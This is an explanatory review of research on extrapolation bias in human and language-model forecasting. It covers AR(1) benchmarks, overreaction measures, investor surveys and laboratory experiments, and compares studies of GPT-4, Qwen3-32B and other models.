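# Do language models inherit human extrapolation biases when they forecast economic and world events?

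## What extrapolation bias is and how it is measured

Extrapolation bias is the tendency to expect a recent trend or level to continue more than the process behind the data warrants. An investor shows this bias by expecting a share to rise for a fourth month only because it rose for the previous three, as does an economist who treats one quarter of fast growth as the new normal. Economists have found the bias in surveys, markets and the laboratory. In a large randomised experiment, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, found that people's forecasts give too much weight to the latest observation even when the series follows a stable rule.

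Language models now make forecasts of the same kind. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text and then train further to follow instructions. Much of that text comes from people who write about prices, growth and politics, presumably with the usual human habits. Anyone with a good benchmark can test whether the models' forecasts show the bias. "Inheritance" is the further claim that they show it because of the human-made data they learned from. A resemblance between human and model errors does not establish this, because a network that has learned to continue patterns in any text might overextend trends even if no human author ever had.

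The practical stakes are easiest to see in finance. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, reports that 57% of investors use AI for stock analysis and research, and that about a third of those use it for final decisions to buy or sell. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) follows the finance scholar Nicholas Barberis in counting overextrapolation among the three psychological biases that matter most for investors, firms and asset prices. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) points out that a lender whose model gives too much weight to a borrower's last few repayments would lend freely in good times and cut back in bad ones. A human-like error is unhelpful to anyone who wants the forecast for its own sake, though a social scientist who uses a model to stand in for survey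 respondents might welcome it.

### How a language model produces a forecast

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from websites, books and academic papers. The training program adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to improve these predictions. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 570 gigabytes of filtered text. A pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, which Gao and colleagues call alignment, developers train it to do so using example answers, people's ratings of its answers, or answers that a program can check.

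Gao and colleagues suspect that models pick up extrapolation bias from both their training text and post-training. Financial journalism, analyst reports and investment forums are full of predictions that recent performance will continue, and the people who rate answers in post-training may believe that returns follow trends. This is a plausible hypothesis about the cause, but a description of the training process cannot prove it.

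To get a forecast, a user writes a prompt and the model generates a reply one token at a time. The forecast is a number in that reply, and no statistical program computes it unless someone connects one. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to 120 monthly returns of an unnamed financial asset and had it fill in three blanks for the next month: the expected return, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance of a worse result, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance of a better one. They left out names to guard against look-ahead bias, which arises when a model's training data already contain the outcomes in the test. Replies vary because the model normally draws each token partly at random, so Bini and colleagues put each of their psychology questions to each model 100 times, while Gao and colleagues set the temperature,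 the parameter that controls the randomness, to zero.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) distinguishes continuing a number series from forecasting discrete events using written evidence. To forecast an event, the model receives a question, such as whether a central bank will cut its rate by June, sometimes with news articles, and replies with a probability. Some researchers build a forecasting agent, which is a language model inside a program that makes it search, reason in steps and combine several estimates. A model could do one of these jobs well and another badly, so a bias in number series is a reason to look for the same bias in event forecasts, but does not show that it exists there.

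### How much extrapolation is right

Nobody can call a forecast too extrapolative without knowing how much extrapolation the data deserve. Experimenters get round the difficulty by generating the data themselves. The usual choice, which Bini and colleagues took over from the human experiments, is the process

x(t+1) = μ + ρx(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the current value, μ is a constant, and the noise is an unpredictable shock that averages zero. The persistence of the process, ρ, lies between 0 and 1 in these experiments. When ρ is below 1, the series has a long-run average of μ/(1 − ρ), and ρ is the share of today's deviation from that average expected to remain next period. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Since the noise averages zero, the best forecast of the next value, given the information the forecaster has, is μ + ρx(t). This forecast is the rational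 benchmark.

If a series has an average of μ = 0, ρ = 0.2 and a current value of 10, the rational forecast for the next period is 0.2 × 10 = 2. A forecaster who perceives ρ = 0.6 correctly expects a fall towards the average but predicts 6, three times the rational forecast. Two periods ahead, the rational forecast is 0.2² × 10 = 0.4, while the same forecaster predicts 0.6² × 10 = 3.6. If the current value is −10 instead, the signs flip and the forecaster is too pessimistic by the same amounts.

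If ρ = 1, every shock is permanent and the series has no average to return to, so the rational forecast from a current value of 10 is 10. A forecaster who carries the latest value forward in full makes no mistake in this case. Following the trend is a bias only when the forecaster follows it further than the series' persistence justifies.

A forecaster can over-extrapolate even when ρ = 1. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in a draft of *Overreaction in Expectations*, describe an old rule of extrapolative expectations that adds a multiple of the latest change to the latest level: forecast = x(t) + φ[x(t) − x(t−1)], with φ above zero. If the series has risen from 4 to 10 and φ is 0.5, the rule gives 13. When ρ = 1 and μ = 0, the last change does not help predict the next one, so the extra 3 is an error.

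Forecasters in these experiments do not know ρ, but the data they see are enough to come close to the benchmark, which uses the true ρ. Afrouzi and colleagues computed the forecasts of a simple statistical learner that estimates the process from the values seen so far, starting with 40 of them. The learner's forecasts were close to the benchmark, while the participants' were much further from it.

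Outside the laboratory, the true process is unknown, so researchers judge forecasts against what happened afterwards. In the weekly data used by Chen and colleagues, stocks that had recently done well tended to do slightly worse the following week. The correct weight on recent returns is therefore negative, and any positive weight is too high, although the same forecasting habit would be harmless at ρ = 1.

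### Recency, overreaction, optimism and overconfidence

Several other biases can produce forecasts that look much the same, and studies do not always keep them apart.

Recency bias means giving the latest observations or news more weight than their information value justifies. Suppose twelve readings are equally informative, and the first eleven are 0 and the latest is 12. Their average is 1, but a forecaster who puts half the total weight on the latest reading would estimate 6. Recency bias and extrapolation often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A gambler who bets on black after seeing three reds in a row gives the last few spins far too much weight, yet expects a reversal. An investor who expects the average return of a boom decade to continue through the next one is extrapolating, but gives the last month no extra weight.

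Overreaction is wider than either. It means changing a forecast too much in response to new information of any sort, and underreaction means changing it too little. If one poor jobs report justifies raising the probability of a recession from 10% to 20%, the forecaster who goes to 50% overreacts and the one who stops at 12% underreacts. Extrapolation is one route to overreaction. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, set out another, in which the forecaster trusts a private source too much. They model a rational forecaster who receives a noisy signal of a value not yet visible and updates by the rule

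new estimate = old estimate + λ(signal − old estimate)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the reliability of the signal. In their experiment the shocks to the series and the errors in the signal have equal variance, which makes the correct λ one half. With an old estimate of 0 and a signal of 10, the new estimate should be 5. Someone who believes the signal's error variance to be a quarter of what it is uses λ = 0.8 and says 8. No view about trends enters into it, because the estimate concerns the present value. (In their data, misjudged persistence explained far more of people's overreaction than misplaced trust did.)

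Optimism is a tendency to forecast too high, whatever came before. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o forecast the next month's return for 500 randomly chosen cases, its forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the past returns in the prompts and 1.12% for the returns that followed. After bad news, an optimist still forecasts too high while an extrapolator forecasts too low, so a test that uses only rising series cannot distinguish the two.

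Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure optimism without using actual outcomes. They asked models separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure in the same scenario, and classed fourteen of sixteen models as optimistic. Their index is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100. A model that gives 70% for success and 45% for failure therefore scores +15, while one that gives 70% and 15% scores −15, even though the second set of answers is surely more optimistic. The index measures inconsistency between the two answers, which may not amount to optimism.

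Overconfidence in a forecast means too much certainty. It affects the forecast's spread, while the other biases affect its centre. GPT-4o's low and high estimates should have contained the actual return in 80% of cases, but they did so in about 69%. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns would have achieved 78%. A forecaster can be overconfident even when the centre is exactly right, or extrapolate wildly without being overconfident if the intervals are wide enough.

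### Three ways to measure the bias

One measure is the weight that forecasts place on past values. The researcher collects many forecasts together with the data each was based on, and fits the equation

forecast = a + β₀r(t) + β₁r(t−1) + β₂r(t−2) + … + error

in which r(t) is the latest return, r(t−1) the one before, and so on. A positive β means that a higher past return raises the forecast. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave twelve months of returns on large American companies to Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba whose parameters anyone can download, and obtained a β₀ of 0.394: each extra percentage point of return last month raised the forecast for next month by about 0.39 of a point. By itself that number is a description. It turns into evidence of bias when someone fits the same equation with actual returns on the left-hand side and finds that the past deserved a smaller weight, or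 a negative one.

Chen and colleagues also use a compressed version with two numbers. One is the overall strength with which forecasts respond to past returns. The other is a decay factor, which sets how that response is divided among the past twelve weeks. With a decay factor of 0.5, the latest week gets half of the total weight, the week before gets a quarter, and the one before that gets an eighth. With a decay factor of 0.9, the latest week gets only about 14%. The compressed version is useful because it separates extrapolation (the overall strength) from recency (the decay).

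For artificial series, perceived persistence is a more direct measure. The researcher regresses forecasts of the next value on the current value, and the slope is the ρ implied by the forecasts. The forecaster in the example above, who says 6 when the value is 10, −6 when it is −10 and 3 when it is 5, has a perceived persistence of 0.6, compared with a true persistence of 0.2. In an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, participants forecast as though ρ were about 0.62 when it was actually 0.2. For forecasts several periods ahead, the slope estimates a power of the perceived ρ, so a slope of 0.36 at two periods again means a perceived ρ of 0.6. This measure can be compared directly with the true ρ, but it requires data that follow the simple process and forecasters who know nothing beyond the series itself, which rules out most forecasts of real economies.

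The third measure was built for those. It relates forecast errors to forecast revisions, an approach that the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced in 2015 for survey data. The error is the outcome minus the forecast. The revision is the current forecast minus the forecast that the same person made of the same outcome one period earlier. The researcher then fits

outcome − forecast = a + b(forecast − earlier forecast) + noise

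For rational forecasters, b is zero, because if their revisions predicted their errors, they could have used that fact to forecast better. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, read a negative b as overreaction, since it means that outcomes fall short of the forecast after upward revisions. A positive b means that outcomes exceed the forecast after upward revisions, so the forecaster revised too little.

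The running example shows why b is negative. Suppose the series was at 0 last period, so the forecaster who perceives ρ = 0.6 expected it to be at 0 next period. The series now jumps to 10, and the forecaster raises that forecast to 6, a revision of 6. The outcome will average 2, so the error averages −4. Over a long run of such forecasts, as the series rises and falls, b is about −0.52.

This measure needs only forecasts and outcomes, so economists can apply it to surveys that go back decades. A negative b indicates overreaction, but it does not show that extrapolation is the cause, because forecasters who are overconfident in their private signals also produce a negative b. Random noise in the forecasts also pushes b below zero, since the forecast appears on both sides of the equation.

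### Calibration and the errors it can miss

Forecasts of events are usually given as probabilities, and researchers usually judge them in two other ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters are people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

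A forecaster can be well calibrated and still have extrapolation bias. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about whether a price will be higher next month, 50 of them asked after the price has risen and 50 after it has fallen, and says 60% every time. The price then goes up in 25 of the cases that follow a rise and 35 of the cases that follow a fall. Calibration is perfect because the price went up in 60 of the 100 cases. But the right probability was 50% after a rise and 70% after a fall, so the forecasts were 10 points too high after rises and 10 points too low after falls.

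The forecaster in the example pays no attention to the trend but still meets the definition of extrapolation, because prices there tend to reverse, and someone who ignores a reversal expects more continuation than the process warrants. A cruder extrapolator, who said 70% after rises and 50% after falls, would fail an ordinary calibration check at both levels if the sample contained nothing else. With enough other questions whose errors ran the opposite way, the same forecaster would pass. Cho and Koshiyama make a related criticism of standard calibration statistics, which add up the sizes of errors and discard their direction. Finding the bias requires sorting the questions by what happened before the forecast.

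The Brier score does penalize the mistake, but only slightly. The forecaster who says 60% throughout scores 0.24, while one who knew about the reversals and said 50% after rises and 70% after falls would score 0.23. Over 100 questions, luck alone typically shifts the difference between their scores by about 0.01, which is as large as the difference itself.

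## How human forecasters misjudge trends

The longest record of human extrapolation comes from surveys of investors. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) assembled six such surveys, covering various parts of the period from 1963 to 2011. One polled individual investors through Gallup, another polled the finance chiefs of large American companies, and a third tracked the outlook of more than 120 investment newsletters. These groups tended to become optimistic at the same times. The correlation between Gallup's investors and the finance chiefs was 0.77, and the average across all pairs of surveys was 0.43.

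Past returns drove much of this shared optimism. After a year in which share prices had risen by 20%, Gallup's respondents expected the next year's return to be about 1.8 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have. Their expectations peaked at about 14% in January 2000, just before technology shares crashed, and were lowest, at about 4%, in February 2009, a month before American shares began a long recovery. On average across the surveys, respondents gave a return from four quarters earlier about 10% of the weight they gave the latest quarter's. Earnings growth, unemployment and interest rates explained little of their expectations once Greenwood and Shleifer had allowed for past returns and the level of prices.

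If these expectations were unbiased, each extra point of expected return would go with an extra point of actual return. In the Gallup data, each extra point instead went with a return about 2 points lower over the next 12 months and about 7.5 points lower over the next 36. The 12-month estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero, but it is clearly below the one-point increase that unbiased expectations would imply. The 36-month estimate is statistically stronger, but the Gallup series covers only about five separate three-year periods, including two crashes. The newsletter series is better evidence because it starts in 1963, and it also shows lower returns following optimism at both horizons.

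Greenwood and Shleifer argue that investors acted on their survey answers, since Gallup's measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the flow of money into share funds. This is their reply to economists who distrust such surveys because respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Forecasts of company profits show the same pattern. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) found that good news makes people too optimistic about long-term earnings growth, and that disappointing earnings and low returns follow.

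### Weekly stock rankings

*Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section* (Da, Huang and Jin, 2020) examines how investors judge one stock against another, which surveys about the whole market do not show. It uses data from Forcerank, an online contest in which players ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do over the next week. Between February 2016 and December 2017, 1,045 people entered 12,798 rankings in 1,396 contests. Players could not see each other's rankings, and they earned points only for accuracy.

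Each player's top-ranked stock scored ten and the bottom-ranked one scored one. Da and colleagues averaged the scores and related them to each stock's returns over the previous 12 weeks, measured against the average of the ten stocks. A stock that had beaten the others by 10 percentage points in the latest week scored about 1.7 points higher. Each weekly return had 55% of the weight of the next week's, so a return from four weeks earlier had about 9% of the weight of the latest one. In the investor surveys, where most of the forecasts were for the next six or twelve months, returns took a year to lose that much influence. People seem to give older returns more weight when they forecast over longer periods.

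Returns below the group's average affected players' scores more than returns above it. The estimated overall responses were 78 and 18, respectively, and most of the difference arose because below-average returns affected scores for longer. The estimates imply that a 10-point shortfall in the latest week lowered a stock's score by about 1.6, while a 10-point lead raised it by about 1.7. Four weeks later, the shortfall still lowered the score by about 0.7, while the lead no longer had any effect. Da and colleagues suggest that bad returns are more salient. They also found that players gave more weight to returns from weeks when a stock was heavily in the news.

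Professionals extrapolated less. The 72 players who said they worked in finance gave the latest week's returns less than half the weight that amateurs did, and they looked further back. But practice did not reduce extrapolation. Of the 35 most active players, only one clearly bet against recent returns, and the group's reliance on past returns generally grew over time.

The stocks that players ranked highly later did worse than the ones they ranked low. Buying the low-ranked stocks and selling the high-ranked ones would have earned about 18% a year after adjustment for standard risk factors. Extrapolation explains only part of this, because the part of the rankings that past returns could not explain also predicted performance in the wrong direction. Da and colleagues found a similar pattern in real trades, where more money was at stake than in the game. In a discount broker's records from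 1991 to 1996, past returns influenced frequent traders' first purchases of a stock in almost the same proportions as they influenced the players' rankings.

### Forecasting a series with a known rule

In *Overreaction and Working Memory*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020) recruited 207 people online and gave each a series with a persistence (ρ) of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Each person saw 40 past values, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, with one new value appearing after each round. A perfectly rational forecaster could expect to earn about $5 for accuracy on top of a fixed $1.80.

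People overreacted most when the series was least persistent. When the true persistence, ρ, was 1, they perceived it as about 1. When ρ was 0.6, they forecast as though it were 0.85, and when ρ was 0, as though it were 0.45. With a ρ of 0, each value is independent of the one before, so the right forecast after a value of 10 is the average, 0, but a typical participant forecast 4.5.

Participants' ignorance of the rule that generated the series cannot be the main cause of their errors. Afrouzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 computer science and engineering students at MIT and told half of them that the series was an AR(1) process, without giving the value of ρ. The two halves made nearly identical errors. Duffy and colleagues gave participants the whole formula, including the value of ρ, and participants still overreacted, even when ρ was 0.

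In a later version of their study, Afrouzi and colleagues report that overreaction grows with the forecast horizon, in tests of up to ten periods ahead. Overreaction fell when they drew a red line at zero, the series' true average, or made participants click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast. Neither change told people anything new about the series, so the latest value must have had some of its influence simply because people were looking at it.

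### Why averages underreact while individuals overreact

Professional economic forecasts can show underreaction when averaged but overreaction when examined individually. Coibion and Gorodnichenko measured the link between errors and revisions in the average forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American poll, and found underreaction. Bordalo and colleagues applied the same measure to individual forecasters across 22 economic and financial series and mostly found overreaction, which was stronger for the less persistent series, as in the laboratory.

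Both results can be true if forecasters have different information. Suppose everyone starts with a forecast of 0 for a figure whose true value is 10, and each forecaster then receives a noisy private signal. The best forecast is half the signal, but everyone overreacts and uses 70% of it. A forecaster with a signal of 16 forecasts 11.2 instead of 8, and one with a signal of 4 forecasts 2.8 instead of 2. Across many forecasters, the errors in the signals cancel out, so the average signal is 10 and the average forecast is 7, which is too low. In this example, the coefficient on revisions, b, is about −0.29 for individuals and +0.43 for the average. If everyone were rational, the average forecast would be even lower, at 5. Underreaction in the average forecast is therefore not evidence that individual forecasters underreact.

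In a laboratory experiment by Duffy and colleagues, individuals who received private signals overreacted, while their average forecast underreacted. This split disappeared when there were no private signals. But differences in information do not explain every case of underreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues found underreaction in individual stock analysts' sales forecasts for most companies, although less of it where sales growth was less persistent.

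Forecasters' errors also depend on how much time has passed since a shock. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that expectations react too little at first to the main shocks behind booms and recessions, then overshoot. They concluded that forecasters have noisy, differing information and also extrapolate too much. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, studied average forecasts of American output after news about oil supply pushed up prices, and argued that over-extrapolation could produce both the early underreaction and the later overshoot.

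The argument depends on effects that build up before they fade. Suppose an oil shock lowers output by 1% in the first quarter, 3% in the second, 4% in the third and 2% in the fourth. Forecasters who expect every quarter to resemble the last will predict a 1% loss for the second quarter, which is too small, and a 4% loss for the fourth, which is too large. A researcher who looked only at the early forecasts would call this underreaction, while one who looked only at the later forecasts would call the same habit overreaction. Cai finds that the bias can last for many quarters.

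### Overconfidence, and the people who do better

People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. In the surveys of finance chiefs, respondents gave a range for the stock market's return over the next year that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time. In 2013 Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey reported that the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. If returns followed a bell curve and the chiefs' central forecasts were right, the ranges were little more than a third as wide as they should have been. Chen and colleagues cite this study as a human comparison for their test of a model's ranges.

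People are not always overconfident when they state probabilities. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) notes that survey respondents overstate the chance of unlikely events and understate the chance of likely ones. Their probabilities are too close to the middle, whereas the finance chiefs' ranges were too narrow. Which error appears can therefore depend on how a researcher asks about uncertainty.

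The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some people forecast much better than others. In the first of his two large projects, described in his 2005 book, 284 experts forecast political and economic events over about two decades. Simple formulas that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts on average. Many political conditions persist, so assuming they will continue is often sensible.

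From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Each year they named roughly the most accurate 2% superforecasters. As a group, the superforecasters stayed well ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. They tended to start with how often similar events had happened in the past, then revise their forecasts often and in small steps. Starting from past frequencies is a sensible defence against relying too much on the latest news, though a good tournament score does not prove that someone is free of extrapolation bias.

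### What the main theories predict

Older theories of extrapolation assume that people forecast with a fixed rule, such as adding part of the latest change to the latest value. Afrouzi and colleagues found that under such rules, perceived persistence is nearly the same regardless of the series' true persistence (ρ). In their data, people adapted to the series, but perceived persistence rose with ρ by less than it should have.

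Bordalo and colleagues favour a theory called diagnostic expectations. It builds on an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people judge by what seems representative. After good news, they give too much weight to the outcomes that the news has made more likely, even if those outcomes are still improbable. In the simplest version,

forecast = rational forecast + θ(rational forecast − previous rational forecast of the same outcome)

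where θ measures the strength of the bias. Suppose that a series with an average of 0 and ρ = 0.6 jumps from 0 to 10. The rational forecast of the next value rises from 0 to 6, so with θ = 0.5 people say 9. If ρ is 0, the rational forecast is 0 both before and after the jump. There is no change to exaggerate, and the theory predicts no overreaction. That is where it fails, since people in both experiments overreacted at ρ = 0.

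Afrouzi and colleagues instead propose that people misjudge trends because paying attention to past data takes effort. In their theory, a forecaster has to judge the long-run average of the series and uses the latest value as a first guess. Improving the guess means going through older values, and most people stop too soon. Suppose the true average is 0, the latest value is 10, and they stop halfway between the two. They then put the average at 5, and if ρ is 0.2, they predict 5 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 6.

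The table compares the two theories with the experiment. The theoretical figures are illustrative, calculated with θ = 0.5 for diagnostic expectations and the halfway guess for costly attention.

| True persistence | Perceived persistence in the experiment | Diagnostic expectations | Costly attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| 1 | about 1 | 1 | 1 |

A larger θ would not rescue diagnostic expectations, because the prediction in the top row is 0 for any θ.

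Duffy and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that people overestimate ρ. They estimate that this wholly or partly explains the errors of 80% of the participants who overreacted. It is hard to distinguish from costly attention using forecasts of the next value, because someone who believes that ρ is 0.6 also forecasts 6 after a value of 10. The two explanations predict different forecasts further ahead. Five periods out, someone who only overestimates ρ forecasts 0.6⁵ × 10, or about 0.8, while someone who has misjudged the average still forecasts about 5. The right answer is almost exactly 0. In the data of Afrouzi and colleagues, overreaction does not fade at long horizons, which favours the explanation that people misjudge the average. Duffy and colleagues asked only about the current value and the next one, so they could not run this test.

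Participants' implied long-run average was close to the true one. This is what one would expect if attention is costly, though it may look like evidence against that theory. If people's idea of the average moves up and down with each new value, it will be wrong in most rounds but about right when averaged over many.

Limited memory leads to similar predictions. Afrouzi and colleagues describe a model by Rava Azeredo da Silveira, Yeji Sung and Michael Woodford in which people remember the past imprecisely and so sensibly rely more on the latest value. The clicking test suggests that forgetting is only part of the explanation, since participants who could still see the older values made better forecasts once they had to look at one of them. None of these accounts by itself explains why people's ranges are too narrow, but a version of diagnostic expectations by Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025)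 predicts both overconfidence and overreaction.

### The human signatures

A model that forecasts too high after a rise has one thing in common with people, but many crude forecasting rules would do the same. The human record is more specific, and a model with human-like extrapolation should show most of the following:

- Its stock forecasts rise with past returns even where actual returns tend to reverse, and most of the weight falls on the latest few periods.
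- Losses go on lowering its forecasts for weeks after gains of the same size have stopped raising them.
- Its perceived persistence is about 0.45 when the true value is 0, and the gap closes as the true value approaches 1.
- Its overreaction is larger at longer horizons, and shrinks when something draws attention to older values or to the average.
- Being told what kind of process generates the data makes little difference.
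- When separate runs receive different private signals, each run overreacts while their average underreacts. Repeated answers to an identical prompt cannot test this, because they all rest on the same information.
- After a shock whose effects build up slowly, its forecasts move too little at first and too far later.
- Its 80% ranges contain the outcome much less than 80% of the time.

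## Forecasts of artificial number series

Artificial series are the cleanest way to look for these signatures in a language model. Unlike with share prices or growth figures, experimenters know the best forecast, and no model can have memorised what comes next because they draw fresh random numbers.

Two research groups have adapted Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment on people for language models, and their results seem to conflict. Bini and colleagues found that large models forecast the next value almost rationally, while Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B overreacted at every level of persistence. The groups used different models, prompts and measures of bias, and the choice of measure strongly affects the results.

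### Large and small models

Bini and colleagues simulated 100 series for each of six values of ρ, from 0 to 1, whose shocks had a standard deviation of 20. A model was given a chart of the first 40 values and forecast the next two. It was then given the conversation so far and a chart with one more value, and forecast again, for five rounds in all. Only six of their twelve models could read charts: three large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three smaller ones from the same companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash).

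The large models' perceived persistence for the next value was close to the true ρ throughout. The small models' perceived persistence was too high, and the gap was widest when ρ was low, as it is in people.

Size may not be the whole reason, since there were only three pairs of models and the models in a pair can differ in other ways. For example, Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash by training it to imitate a larger model, a method called distillation.

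The large models did worse in two variants of the test. When they forecast five periods ahead, their perceived persistence rose well above the true ρ, especially when ρ was low. People also overreact more at longer horizons. But the size of the models' error is hard to judge from perceived persistence, because at five periods researchers calculate it by taking the fifth root of the slope. Suppose a model's five-period forecast rises by only 0.3 when the current value rises by 10. The slope is 0.03, and its fifth root is about 0.5. If the true ρ is 0, the model appears to perceive a ρ of 0.5 even though its forecasts are almost exactly right.

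In the other variant, the prompt told the models that the series followed an AR(1) process and gave the formula, but not the value of ρ. This made the large models' forecasts of the next value more biased, whereas the same kind of information made almost no difference to people. Bini and colleagues suggest that extra information can overload a model. The formula may also have led the models to assume a ρ typical of textbook AR(1) examples, which tend to be persistent, instead of estimating it from the chart.

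### Ten questions about beliefs

Bini and colleagues also gave all twelve models ten questions that psychologists have used to expose errors in people's beliefs. Four concern overextrapolation. One of these tests whether the model neglects sample size by treating a few observations as if they were as reliable as many, an error that makes it easy to see a trend in a short run of good months. Another tests whether it neglects base rates, meaning how common something is in general. Other questions cover the gambler's fallacy, anchoring on an irrelevant number, and overconfidence.

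Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or other. For each model, the table gives the number of questions, out of ten, on which most of its answers were rational.

| Model | Questions with mostly rational answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (smaller) | 5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (older) | 2 |

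Across the four families, newer and larger models gave more rational answers. But on six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, newer models gave more human-like answers than older ones.

The belief questions are weaker evidence about forecasting than the simulated series. The questions come from published research, some of it decades old and widely discussed, so a model may have learned the right answers in training. A model that answers the questions correctly can also still forecast poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on all ten questions but overestimated persistence when it forecast five periods ahead.

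### Overreaction in Qwen3-32B

Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the past values as text, since the model cannot read charts. They asked it for the expected changes over the next one and two periods, and added each to the latest value to get a forecast. They used the same six values of ρ and the same shock size as Bini and colleagues, and collected 1,248 pairs of forecasts for each ρ.

Gao and colleagues measured overreaction by regressing forecast errors on forecast revisions, which gives a negative coefficient when forecasts overreact. The coefficient was −0.456 at ρ = 0 and moved steadily towards zero as persistence rose, reaching −0.260 at ρ = 1. All six estimates were many standard errors from zero. They concluded that the model overreacts as people do, most strongly when the series is least persistent. These results are for the model as Alibaba released it, before they trained it to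 forecast better.

Even if their interpretation is right, Qwen's results differed from the human results when the true ρ was 1. People perceived a ρ of about 1 in that case, so they overreacted little or not at all, but Qwen's coefficient was still clearly negative.

### Demand in stable and unstable markets

A third test comes from operations management, the study of how firms run things like stock and supply. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine published experiments with eleven language models. In one of them, which Kremer and colleagues published in 2011, participants see past demand for a product and forecast the next day's. Some shocks to demand are temporary and others shift it permanently. The experiment measures how far people move their forecasts after an error, using the rule

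new forecast = old forecast + α(latest demand − old forecast)

In the stable market the shocks are temporary, so the forecaster should ignore them and the correct α is 0. In the unstable market most of the movement is permanent, and the correct α is 0.94.

| Forecaster | α in the stable market | α in the unstable market |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
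| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Suppose the old forecast was 100 and demand comes in at 120. In the stable market, the forecast should stay at 100, but people raise it to about 112 and GPT-4 raises it to about 103. In the unstable market, the forecast should rise to about 119. People raise it to 118, but GPT-4 raises it only to about 107.

All eleven models overreacted in the stable market and underreacted in the unstable one, as people do. But the four models in the table reacted less than people in both markets. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as more rational than people on average in experiments with a single decision-maker. In this experiment, this holds only in the stable market. In the unstable market, reacting less was a mistake, and people came much closer to the right answer than any of the four models.

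A model could produce this pattern without expecting trends to continue, just by using a similar α everywhere, somewhere between the two correct values. GPT-4's α rose by 0.17 between the markets when it should have risen by 0.94. People's α rose by 0.30, so they also adapted too little, but they started from a much stronger reaction.

GPT-4's result in the unstable market seems to conflict with Bini and colleagues' finding that it forecast almost rationally even at ρ = 1, where every shock is permanent. The studies' different measures may explain this. After 40 steps, a series with ρ = 1 and shocks of 20 has typically moved more than 120 points from its start. A forecaster who closes only a third of the gap between the previous forecast and the current value each period will usually be within about 20 points of the current value. Comparing forecasts with current values across many such series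 would therefore give a perceived persistence of about 0.95, so the slow adjustment would barely show. Although perceived persistence detects overreaction well in series that revert to an average, it is poor at detecting underreaction in series that wander.

### Size, prompts and reasoning

Model size explains some of the disagreement between the studies. Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but it is probably far larger, so Qwen3-32B's overreaction would fit with that of the small models in the chart test. In the stable demand market, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also reacted less than half as strongly as the smaller Llama and Qwen models.

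The form of the question may matter as much. Bini and colleagues asked for the next value, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the latest value, to imitate the way people who look at a chart start from its last point. But asking for the change favors forecasts close to the latest value. Suppose ρ is 0 and the latest value is 30. The rational answer is a change of −30. A model that is unsure and answers 0 has in effect forecast 30, the same forecast it would make if it believed that ρ was 1. Finding out how much of Qwen's error comes from this wording would require running the same series with a request for levels.

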